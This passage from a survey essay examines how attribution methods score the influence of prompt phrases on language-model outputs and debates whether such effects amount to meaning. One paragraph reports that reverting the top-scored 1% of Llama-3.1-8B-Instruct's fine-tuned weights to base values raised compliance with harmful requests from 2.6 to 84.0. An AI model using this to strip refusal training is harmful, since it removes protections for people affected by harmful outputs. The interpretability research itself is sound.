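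For a chatbot, f has to measure how much of the whole reply stays the same when parts of the prompt are removed. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both scores in this way and finds that comprehensiveness stays limited for every method because a model can write plausible text from memory. If the prompt contains a woman's biography and the model can also produce her birthplace from memory, deleting the sentence that states it may not change the reply. A low score therefore doesn't show that the measure picked the wrong sentence.

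### The circularity of deletion tests

A deletion test favours measures based on deletion. If the test removes a single word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out effect, so no measure can beat a ranking by leave-one-out effects. That ranking's top score would not show whether deletion is a good way to find out what a word does.

The advantage is smaller when the test removes several words. If a prompt contains two redundant instructions, removing either one alone has no effect, so a ranking by leave-one-out effect could put both below an unimportant word. But methods that learn from removing many words at once still have an advantage. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, ahead of gradients and attention. That may be because LIME is more accurate or because it also works by removing words, as the test does, and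 we can't tell which from the scores.

The scores can also be raised without improving the ranking. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) modifies a classifier so that it detects which kind of test input it has received. On the medical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of attention weights rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while accuracy on the task did not change. With random word scores, it rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Random scores contain no information about the model, so the gain must come entirely from how the modified classifier treats incomplete text. Ordinary models aren't modified in this way, but they may also react to text being incomplete, whichever words are missing, which is the earlier objection about strange inputs.

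### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid some of this by setting up tests where they already know the right answer. They train a model to rely on a particular cue, confirm that it does, and check whether a measure ranks the cue first.

Bastings and colleagues created known answers for BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, by adding artificial tokens to some of the training texts. In the simplest version, one token meant the label was 0 and another meant it was 1. In a harder version, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was also present, and in another the label depended on the order of two tokens. Models trained with the tokens labelled new texts containing them almost perfectly, while models trained without them scored 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing. The first group must therefore have been using the tokens.

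The researchers then measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a measure ranked at the top. Averaging their results over three datasets and the three kinds of cue gives:

| Measure | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Gradient norm was the best measure for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Results also depended on details that papers often leave out, such as the choice of baseline. For BERT, integrated gradients scored 0.65 with the mask token as the baseline, but 0.44 with an all-zero baseline. Success with an easy cue didn't guarantee success with a harder one. For the LSTM, gradient times input found single-token cues every time, but on long film reviews its precision was only 0.35 when the cue depended on a second token.

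LIME is built on removal but came second on BERT, so removal methods don't always score best on this kind of test. The results are weak evidence about which measure to use on a chatbot, because both networks are classifiers from before the current generation of models and the best measure differed between them.

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, ran a similar test on six generative models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained examples of a rule and a new case to complete, such as:

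- aa → aaaa
- hh → hhhh
- vvv → vvvvv
- i → ?

The first two examples fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". Only the third shows that the rule is to add two, so the answer is "iii". The real prompts had 10, 50 or 100 examples, and only one of them showed which rule was right. The researchers fine-tuned the models on each task so that they would use this example, and left out the cases that a model got wrong. With ten examples, a random ranking would put the decisive one first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time. Counting the top two is fair because the decisive example identifies the rule only in combination with another one.

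Removing examples by blocking attention to them generally worked best. Among the measures that need less compute, gradient norm frequently beat integrated gradients and attention weights. Gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model which example had been most informative worked better. No method was reliable across all tasks and models, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt.

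Ye and colleagues concede that the success of removal is somewhat obvious, because they designed the task to be unsolvable without the decisive example. Planted-cue tests generally have this problem, because the designer makes the answer depend on the cue and removal measures exactly that dependence. These tests are therefore most informative about gradients, attention and self-reports, although they could still reveal that a removal method fails, for instance because of a poor baseline.

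The cues in both studies also differ from a phrase such as "in one sentence", which affects the form of a whole reply. Hewitt and colleagues' invented word for single-sentence answers would be a closer test case. Its effect is known, and it has no other use in the language. If a measure didn't rank this word first in "Give me a ___ answer" when scoring a one-sentence reply, it would be hard to trust on ordinary instructions.

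### An impossibility theorem

Even a measure that passes such tests may not give users the information they want. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, a positive score does not imply that more of the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature makes no difference. People often draw both conclusions from such scores.

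The theorem, which also appeared in a journal in 2024, covers every method with two properties:

- It is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the baseline's (average) output.
- It is linear, in a specific sense. If the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is what the method would give for that feature's function on its own.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values, have both properties. The gradient norm and gradient times input are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

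It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of inputs the user is asking about, as an all-zero embedding normally would. And it assumes that the model comes from a class that includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent.

An example with one feature shows why the result holds. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and take three functions with straight lines between the values shown:

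| Function | At 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. A and B therefore both score 1, although a slight increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C behave identically near the input but have different scores because their outputs differ at the baseline. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether increasing the input will raise the output. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, since the model could ignore the others.

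Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that tries to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the score alone. Sensitivity is how reliably the test detects one kind, and specificity is how reliably it recognises the other, each for the least favourable model of that kind. The theorem says that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss, which ignores the model altogether, also achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

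Two results suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived cases like function B, which training might rarely produce. The researchers prove that even in a very simple family of curves, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the curves. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested how well each method could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but were no better than guessing on images.

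None of those networks was a language model, and it isn't clear that the theorem's conditions always hold for one. The theorem covers only complete methods, whose scores add up to a required total, and integrated gradients wasn't complete in practice on OLMoE, the model in Nguyen's study. With 200 steps, the scores typically missed the total by 47%. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks changes abruptly along the path from the baseline, and these jumps have no gradient. When Nguyen kept the choice fixed, the typical error fell to 17%.

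Even so, deleting tokens in the order of its scores beat random orders for 91% of the answer tokens. The size of the error in the total correlated only weakly with how well the ranking did (−0.26), so completeness was a weak indicator of whether the ranking was useful.

### Asking the specific question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits only what anyone can infer from the scores. A user can still learn how a model behaves by changing the input and looking at the output. In the example, running the function at 1.1 is enough to distinguish A from B.

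They also calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose a feature can vary over a range of width δ, and the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. The user wants to know whether the output ever moves by ε or more, as opposed to not moving at all. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when features have to vary together. For ten features and the same values, the researchers estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

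Questions about a phrase usually take little compute to answer. An attribution score for "in one sentence", with deletion as the baseline, compares two prompts. It can't show what "in two sentences" would do, since the output for that third prompt could be almost anything, but a researcher can run the third prompt to find out. The theorem's proof assumes features that vary continuously, which words don't, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that it extends to features with enough distinct values. In either case, the practical advice is to decide which change one cares about and then test it by making that change.

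Researchers can judge scores used for screening by whether the changes they suggest work. Feng and colleagues used their Token Distribution Dynamics scores to find words in a prompt that lead to toxic text, and report that acting on those words made the output less toxic. They also report that their scores outperformed earlier measures by a large margin. Given Bastings and colleagues' results, such a claim is best read as applying only to the particular models and tests used.

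### Learning the scores from the test

Researchers who know which test they care about can also train the scores to do well on it. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model's internal components and weights. Its scores show which attention heads or neurons an output depends on, not which phrases in the input, so the paper is relevant to choosing between kinds of method but doesn't settle which measure to use for a phrase.

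The method starts with a score of zero for every component and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random number k.
2. Leave the k components with the highest scores mostly as they are, and replace the activations of the others mostly with those from a different prompt, as in activation patching.
3. Check how far the model still prefers its original answer.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to strengthen that preference.

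Because k varies, the scores have to produce a good set of components at every size, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones.

The researchers tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of a task and a model. The benchmark's main score is based on how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives when only the top components keep their activations:

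faithfulness(k) = (preference with the top k − preference with none) / (preference with all − preference with none)

On the official leaderboard, the method averaged 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because removing components that favour the wrong answer can make the preference stronger than it was in the intact model, so these scores aren't fractions of a perfect score. In an invented example where the preference is −1 with no components, 3 with all of them and 7 with only the top k, faithfulness is (7 − (−1))/(3 − (−1)) = 8/4 = 2.

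Arora and colleagues point out that this score can reward very large values at some set sizes while hiding failures at others, and that large sets of components dominate it. On an alternative score that favours small sets, their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and was slightly worse for others. Its advantage is therefore real but smaller than the scores of 5.6 and 1.95 suggest.

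The circularity of deletion tests is deliberate here, since training and the benchmark both keep the top components and test what survives. The official results use secret test data, so the method hasn't memorised the cases, but it was trained on the same task. Arora and colleagues present this as an answer to the impossibility theorem. Their scores only rank components, so they don't have to be complete or linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues had already called for methods that optimise the user's task directly.

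The new method and the weaker gradient methods also ranked some internal components differently. Their rankings were largely similar for attention heads but differed for the blocks that process each position separately. AttnLRP, the better gradient methods and patching one component at a time gave rankings closer to the new method's. Agreement between methods that work in such different ways makes it harder to attribute the ranking to the quirks of any one of them.

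A second experiment tested whether the learned scores could identify the weights responsible for a behaviour that ordinary users would notice, refusing harmful requests. The researchers scored the differences in weights between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its untuned base version, then restored the top 1% of weights to their base values. The model's score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on school maths problems barely changed, from 81.0% to 79.5%. When they instead chose the 1% with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, compliance rose only to 59.5. The model's score for following ordinary instructions fell from 74.7% to 47.5% with expected gradients, but only to 71.7% with the learned scores.

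## Whether an effect on outputs amounts to meaning

Even if a measure passed every test with a known answer and identified exactly what "in one sentence" changes in a model's output, people could still disagree about whether that change is the phrase's meaning. The modest claim that the measures describe what a phrase does in a particular model is easy to confuse with the strong claim that this effect is the phrase's entire meaning for that model.

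Bad baselines and chance variation can undermine the modest claim. Arguments about whether models mean anything bear only on the strong claim, because a phrase could change the output of a device that meant nothing. An effect on outputs could also be evidence of semantic content without being that content, as a rash is evidence of measles.

The debate is about whether a phrase like "in one sentence" means anything to the model, and whether the words the model writes have a meaning of their own. All sides agree that the phrase means something when a user types it.

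### Meaning as a link to something outside language

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays constant across all its uses. A listener combines this with knowledge of the situation to work out the intent. For instance, someone who says "Do a Napoleon for the camera" is asking for a pose with one hand inside the coat.

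Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn how expressions relate to intents or conventional meanings, because text contains only the expressions. In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reuse something B used to write, such as "Cool idea, great job!" It cannot help when A needs advice on fighting off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

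Newer models have weakened the behavioural part of the argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that these models often give plausible answers to questions like these, so in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. Without the failed replies, the argument rests on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing however good they are, and someone who equates meaning with use has no reason to share it. Bender and Koller's conclusion also covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Chatbots learn from people's ratings too, and often from images, but whether these supply what is missing is a separate question.

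The strong claim is false on this definition, because meaning has to relate a phrase to something outside text, and the effect of "in one sentence" on a model relates the phrase only to more text.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to objects. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. People who know the word have never considered most of these possibilities, but they know roughly that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

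On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "postage stamp" consists mainly in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Reference is one optional part of a word's role. A model could learn much of the rest of that role from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as someone could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have fully human meanings. They compare a model's concepts to the concept of water people had before they knew about H₂O, which was less complete than ours but still had content.

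This position gives the strong claim more support than any other in the debate. Piantadosi and Hill cite an earlier proposal, by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, that a word's meaning is its effect on other mental states. But they have in mind effects on internal states rather than on outputs. They hold that we can determine what a model means by a word only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture or training data. Patching and difference vectors therefore come closer to measuring conceptual role than counting sentences in the reply does.

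*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The survey predates nearly all models in current use.

### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from the premises that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if their producer has the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

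To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, the meaning of "bat" depended on her intention and not on the most natural interpretation. They extend the point to all words, because marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and could belong to any number of possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car only if the speaker is following British conventions, and about a shoe only if she is following Canadian ones. The intention doesn't have to be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

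They defend the second premise by arguing that nothing in a language model plays this role. The model receives numbered tokens that often don't match whole words, it is trained only to predict more tokens, and the same kind of network can process proteins or images. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant.

That last point is true of the initial embedding but not of the later layers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that "bank" near "mud" and "fish" ends up with a different representation from "bank" on its own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper argument is that any set of vectors has endless possible interpretations. But someone could say the same of neurons, so they need an account of how people's concepts avoid the problem. They propose that a person's implicit beliefs consist of internal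 units that correspond to things and vary systematically with the properties of those things. Experiments can investigate whether a model's activations do this.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer externalists, who hold that facts outside a speaker's mind can settle what a word refers to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen discuss someone who knows the name "Peano" only from a website that wrongly credits him with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, so she refers to him even though everything she believes about him is wrong. A model that picked up the name from the same community might refer to him too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that to borrow a name one has to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

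Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the word "and" to argue against conceptual role theory. A model may follow the logical rules for "and" perfectly, accepting "A and B" exactly when it accepts both A and B. But an electrical switch with two inputs can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false. The pattern amounts to the concept "and" only if A and B are statements that can be true or false, and they hold that a model's outputs are not. This reply therefore depends on their main argument and adds no support for it. A defender of conceptual roles can also object that a model, unlike a switch with its single pattern, relates "and" to thousands of other words, which rules out many, though perhaps not all, of the alternative interpretations.

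People learn a lot from a language model's outputs, even if those outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence, and that a passer-by reads as if someone had written it. They call the result ersatz meaning, and accept that reading a chatbot's output this way often gives people true beliefs. They can also fully accept the modest claim about a phrase's effects.

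### How a model's words might connect to the world

Jumbly Grindrod argued in 2024 that philosophers had used the wrong standard by asking whether language models meet the conditions for having thoughts about things. He argued that words have their own conditions for being meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists. He applied two theories of how words get their content. On Gareth Evans's account of names, some people know the bearer of a name, and others can use the name without knowing the bearer by joining an established practice. On Ruth Millikan's account, a word has its meaning because of the function that kept people using it. Grindrod concluded that a model's output can plausibly be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts.

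Neither this conclusion nor Mandelkern and Linzen's supports the strong claim. If a word in a model's reply gets its meaning from a community's history of use, that meaning is not the word's effect in the model, and an experiment on that model alone can't measure it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask instead whether a model's internal states can be about anything. Their vector grounding problem is how the lists of numbers a model computes with could refer to things in the world without a person to interpret them. They argue that training can make this happen in two ways. When developers fine-tune a model on people's preferences, for instance for factual answers, training favours internal states that track how things are, because those states lead to answers that people rate highly. Training on prediction alone may sometimes do the same in limited domains, when tracking some feature of the world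 makes the text predictable. On their account, a state is about something if training selected it for tracking that thing and it goes on to shape the output. They conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and they don't claim that models understand anything.

The argument assumes that a state's function determines what the state is about, which many philosophers dispute. It is also hard to tell what training selected for. Raters reward answers they believe are true, so a state that tracks raters' beliefs could do as well as one that tracks the truth.

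Beckmann and Queloz think that the question of whether models understand calls for something more informative than yes or no. They distinguish three levels, each with its own evidence from inside models:

- A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature unites many descriptions of the same thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions.
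- A model understands the state of the world when it connects such features into facts and keeps them up to date. Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, kept track of which squares held the current player's discs, which held the opponent's and which were empty. When researchers edited this internal board, the network's moves changed to match.
- A model has principled understanding when it replaces memorised cases with a general method. A tiny network that learned addition on a "clock" with 113 hours at first memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get almost all new sums right too, because it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle.

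They stress that these forms of understanding remain radically different from human ones. The evidence for the second and third levels comes mostly from small networks in closed domains, where the researchers knew what to look for. The taxi-route models are a counterexample, since they had no coherent map of Manhattan. Still, the positive findings bear directly on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise. Each square of Othello-GPT's internal board corresponds to a square of a real board and varies with what is on that square, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit belief.

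### Recovering entailment from probabilities

If next-token probabilities contain semantic information, we should be able to extract some of it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that entailment can be recovered exactly under certain assumptions about the people who wrote the text.

The simplest case assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Suppose half of all speakers have one cat and half have two. Those with one cat can say "I have a cat" or "I have exactly one cat", and those with two can say "I have a cat" or "I have two cats". Each speaker says two sentences, each chosen at random, and may say the same one twice.

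| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability of this pair | Probability of saying the first sentence twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats" | "I have a cat" | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| "I have a cat" | "I have two cats" | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The two probabilities are equal in the first row, where the first sentence entails the second, and unequal in the second row, where it doesn't. Merrill and colleagues prove that this pattern always holds for such speakers. The test uses only the probabilities of texts and requires no observation of what the texts describe.

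People don't talk like that, so the main theorem assumes speakers who follow principles proposed by the philosopher Paul Grice. They say what they believe, and they prefer sentences that tell the listener a lot for little effort. The listener takes in everything the first time, so repetition conveys nothing. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when this score is zero:

log p(xy) − log p(x, end) − log p(yy) + log p(y, end)

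Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x, end) is the probability that it consists of x alone. The first two terms compare saying y after x with stopping after x, and the last two make the same comparison with y in place of x. If x entails y, then y is exactly as redundant after x as it is after itself.

The theorem requires the true probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would require a collection of texts with about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. Language models can supply the probabilities without counting, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that real models would be accurate enough. The score includes p(yy), the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row, and little in the models' training would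 make them estimate this accurately. The test worked better than chance on an artificial language with seven possible utterances.

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the score on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using four standard collections of sentence pairs. It separated entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and usually did so better with models that predicted text better. But the direction was the opposite of what the theory predicted. Entailed sentences should have been unusually improbable, because they are redundant, but they were more probable than other sentences. The predicted direction held for constructed examples with "and" and "or".

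The most likely source of the problem is the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. The researchers took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. They did in 0.24% to 1.88% of cases, depending on the source. By a conservative estimate, speakers who avoid redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about 0.001% of the time. Many of the entailed sentences were repetitions, such as a reviewer's repeated complaint about a lemon in his beer, and many others were summaries or conclusions. A related complication is that some repetitions only look redundant. In the experiments in *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), language models mostly produced such repetitions where people do.

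A modified theory, in which speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, did not explain the reversal. The researchers suggest that people like to state a conclusion once they have explained it, which fits the reviews but doesn't yet predict the difference between "and" and "or". They also acknowledge that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could have caused the reversal.

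These experiments are good evidence that the probabilities contain information about entailment, but they also show why no particular pattern in the probabilities should be treated as the entailment relation itself. The researchers needed human-labelled sentence pairs to find out which direction the score worked in, and explaining that direction requires a theory of why people write what they write.

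### The morning star and the evening star

The effect of a phrase on a model's outputs depends on what the phrase means, what the model has learned about the world, and which replies its training rewarded. This is the most general objection to inferring a phrase's meaning from measures of its effect.

"The morning star" and "the evening star" both name the planet Venus. Suppose a model continues two sentences about them as follows, with invented probabilities:

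| Text so far | Next word | After "the morning star" | After "the evening star" | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We watched … until it faded at" | "sunrise" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 nats |
| | "sunset" | 0.05 | 0.80 | |
| | anything else | 0.15 | 0.15 | |
| "The planet that people call … is" | "Venus" | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.003 nats |
| | anything else | 0.10 | 0.15 | |

The divergence is more than half of the maximum in the first sentence and close to zero in the second. If semantic content is only what an expression refers to, the measure is wrong in the first sentence, because it gives a large difference between two names for the same thing.

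Gottlob Frege introduced this example in 1892 to argue that reference is not enough to account for meaning. Someone can learn something new from being told that the morning star is the evening star, but not from being told that the morning star is the morning star. He concluded that the two expressions differ in sense, the way each presents its referent. "The morning star" presents Venus as a bright object seen before dawn, and "the evening star" presents it as a bright object seen after dusk. The first row of the table reflects this difference, and a measure that missed it would be worse.

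So the difference isn't a fault in the measure, but it is only partly a difference in sense. "The Morning Star" is also a British newspaper, and a morning star is a medieval club with spikes. Continuations about trade unions or armour would raise the divergence just as much as continuations about dawn. Beliefs also contribute. People who learn that both names refer to Venus will then expect different sentences after "the evening star", though few would say the phrase has changed its meaning in English.

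The best reply is that researchers can vary beliefs and tasks and check which differences remain. They could put "The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus" at the start of both prompts. Any difference that came from not knowing this should shrink, while the difference about the time of day should remain. They can also compare a chatbot with its untuned version. For the ban on commas, this comparison suggested that the assistant training caused the effect.

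Measuring a phrase's effect on a model's outputs can only partly separate the phrase's meaning from the model's beliefs and training. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no sharp line between what is true because of a word's meaning and what is true because of how the world is. If he was right, nobody can fully separate meaning from belief in people either, and it would be unfair to demand that a measure do so. Piantadosi and Hill accept something like this when they treat the discovery that water is H₂O as enriching the concept "water". The mixture is not a problem for the more modest claim that the measure describes how the phrase works in the model, since beliefs and training are part of how it works.

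### Effects without relevant content

Some words change a model's output even though their content is irrelevant to it. Examples are the filler tokens in unreadable prompts and the "and" whose removal changed a later word in a model's reasoning. If a word's effect on the output were its meaning, these words would have a meaning for the model that no English speaker could find in them.

Saying that every effect a word has on a model's outputs is part of its meaning explains nothing about any particular word, because the claim can't be wrong. The word "lack", which made replies terse, does give a little support to the view that these effects are meanings that models have and people don't share.

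A better reply is that an effect should count as meaning only if it recurs across many contexts, survives a change of baseline and combines with other words in a regular way. The "and" that decided between two nearly tied words would probably fail this test, because removing it from most other passages would either leave the model's choice of word unchanged or favour some other word. The phrase "in one sentence" would probably pass. Similarly, an irrelevant number can influence a person's estimate of a price, but nobody concludes that the number means something about the price or that the person doesn't understand numbers.

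If this reply is right, effects can still be evidence of content. But the strong claim fails in its simplest form, because we need something other than the effect itself to determine which effects count.

### Different contents with the same effect

A request for a pancake recipe "in under 5,000 words" will probably get the same reply as a request for one "in under 6,000 words", because a pancake recipe is normally far shorter than either limit. The phrases still differ in meaning, so we would be wrong to conclude from this request alone that they are synonyms.

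That case is easy to deal with because the two have different effects in other contexts. A researcher could ask the model which limit is stricter, or whether a 5,500-word essay would be allowed. Definitions that use every possible context are designed to capture such differences, although a finite experiment can always miss a context that reveals one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which no context would help. They imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the text had the same statistics, training would produce the same model, with the same output for every prompt. Every measure would then give the same result for both languages, even though the words in the training text meant different things.

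If "dog" meant "tree" in English* and nothing else changed, the statistics would change, because people would write about dogs with leaves. To keep the statistics fixed, the meanings of all the words have to change together, so that every sentence people write still fits what they are talking about. This changes what the words refer to, but "dog" keeps its relations to all the other words and so, on Piantadosi and Hill's view, keeps most of its meaning.

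Hilary Putnam made a similar point about people in 1975. He imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person there could have the same inner states as someone on Earth and still use "water" to refer to a different liquid. If Putnam was right, examining a person's brain wouldn't settle what their words refer to, but it would be strange to conclude that people mean nothing.

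The English* case therefore counts heavily against the strong claim if meaning includes reference, though it doesn't show that models mean nothing. Two phrases with identical effects on a model could refer to different things, and no experiment on the model would reveal the difference.

### Uses can be mistaken

A child who calls a cow "horse" has used the word incorrectly. Kripke argued in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein that facts about how people are disposed to use a word can't explain this, because how someone will use a word is not the same as how they ought to use it. Equating a phrase's meaning with its effect on a model's outputs has the same problem. Suppose a model reliably answers requests for a recipe "in one sentence" with three sentences. A user would say that it misunderstood the phrase, or understood and failed to comply. But if the phrase's meaning for the model is just its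 effect, then for this model "in one sentence" means something like "in three sentences", and the model has made no mistake.

Averaging over more contexts doesn't help, since a model can be wrong consistently. The most promising reply uses Millikan's idea of function, which Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument also relies on. Hearts have the function of pumping because pumping kept animals with hearts alive, so a heart that stops is malfunctioning. In the same way, if developers rewarded replies that kept to the requested length, the internal state that responds to "in one sentence" has the function of keeping the reply to one sentence, and a three-sentence reply would be a malfunction.

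This reply does make room for mistakes, though the function may be unclear. If raters also liked answers with a few extra cooking tips, the state's function might be to please raters, in which case three sentences could be exactly right. The reply also makes meaning depend on the history of training rather than on the effect. Two models with identical parameters but different histories would give the same results in every removal, gradient and patching experiment, yet their internal states could have different functions.

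Researchers who measure how often models follow instructions routinely count mistakes without any theory of functions. They compare the effect of "in one sentence" with what competent speakers understand the phrase to mean. This works well, but it uses the phrase's semantic content as the standard, which the strong claim was supposed to make unnecessary.
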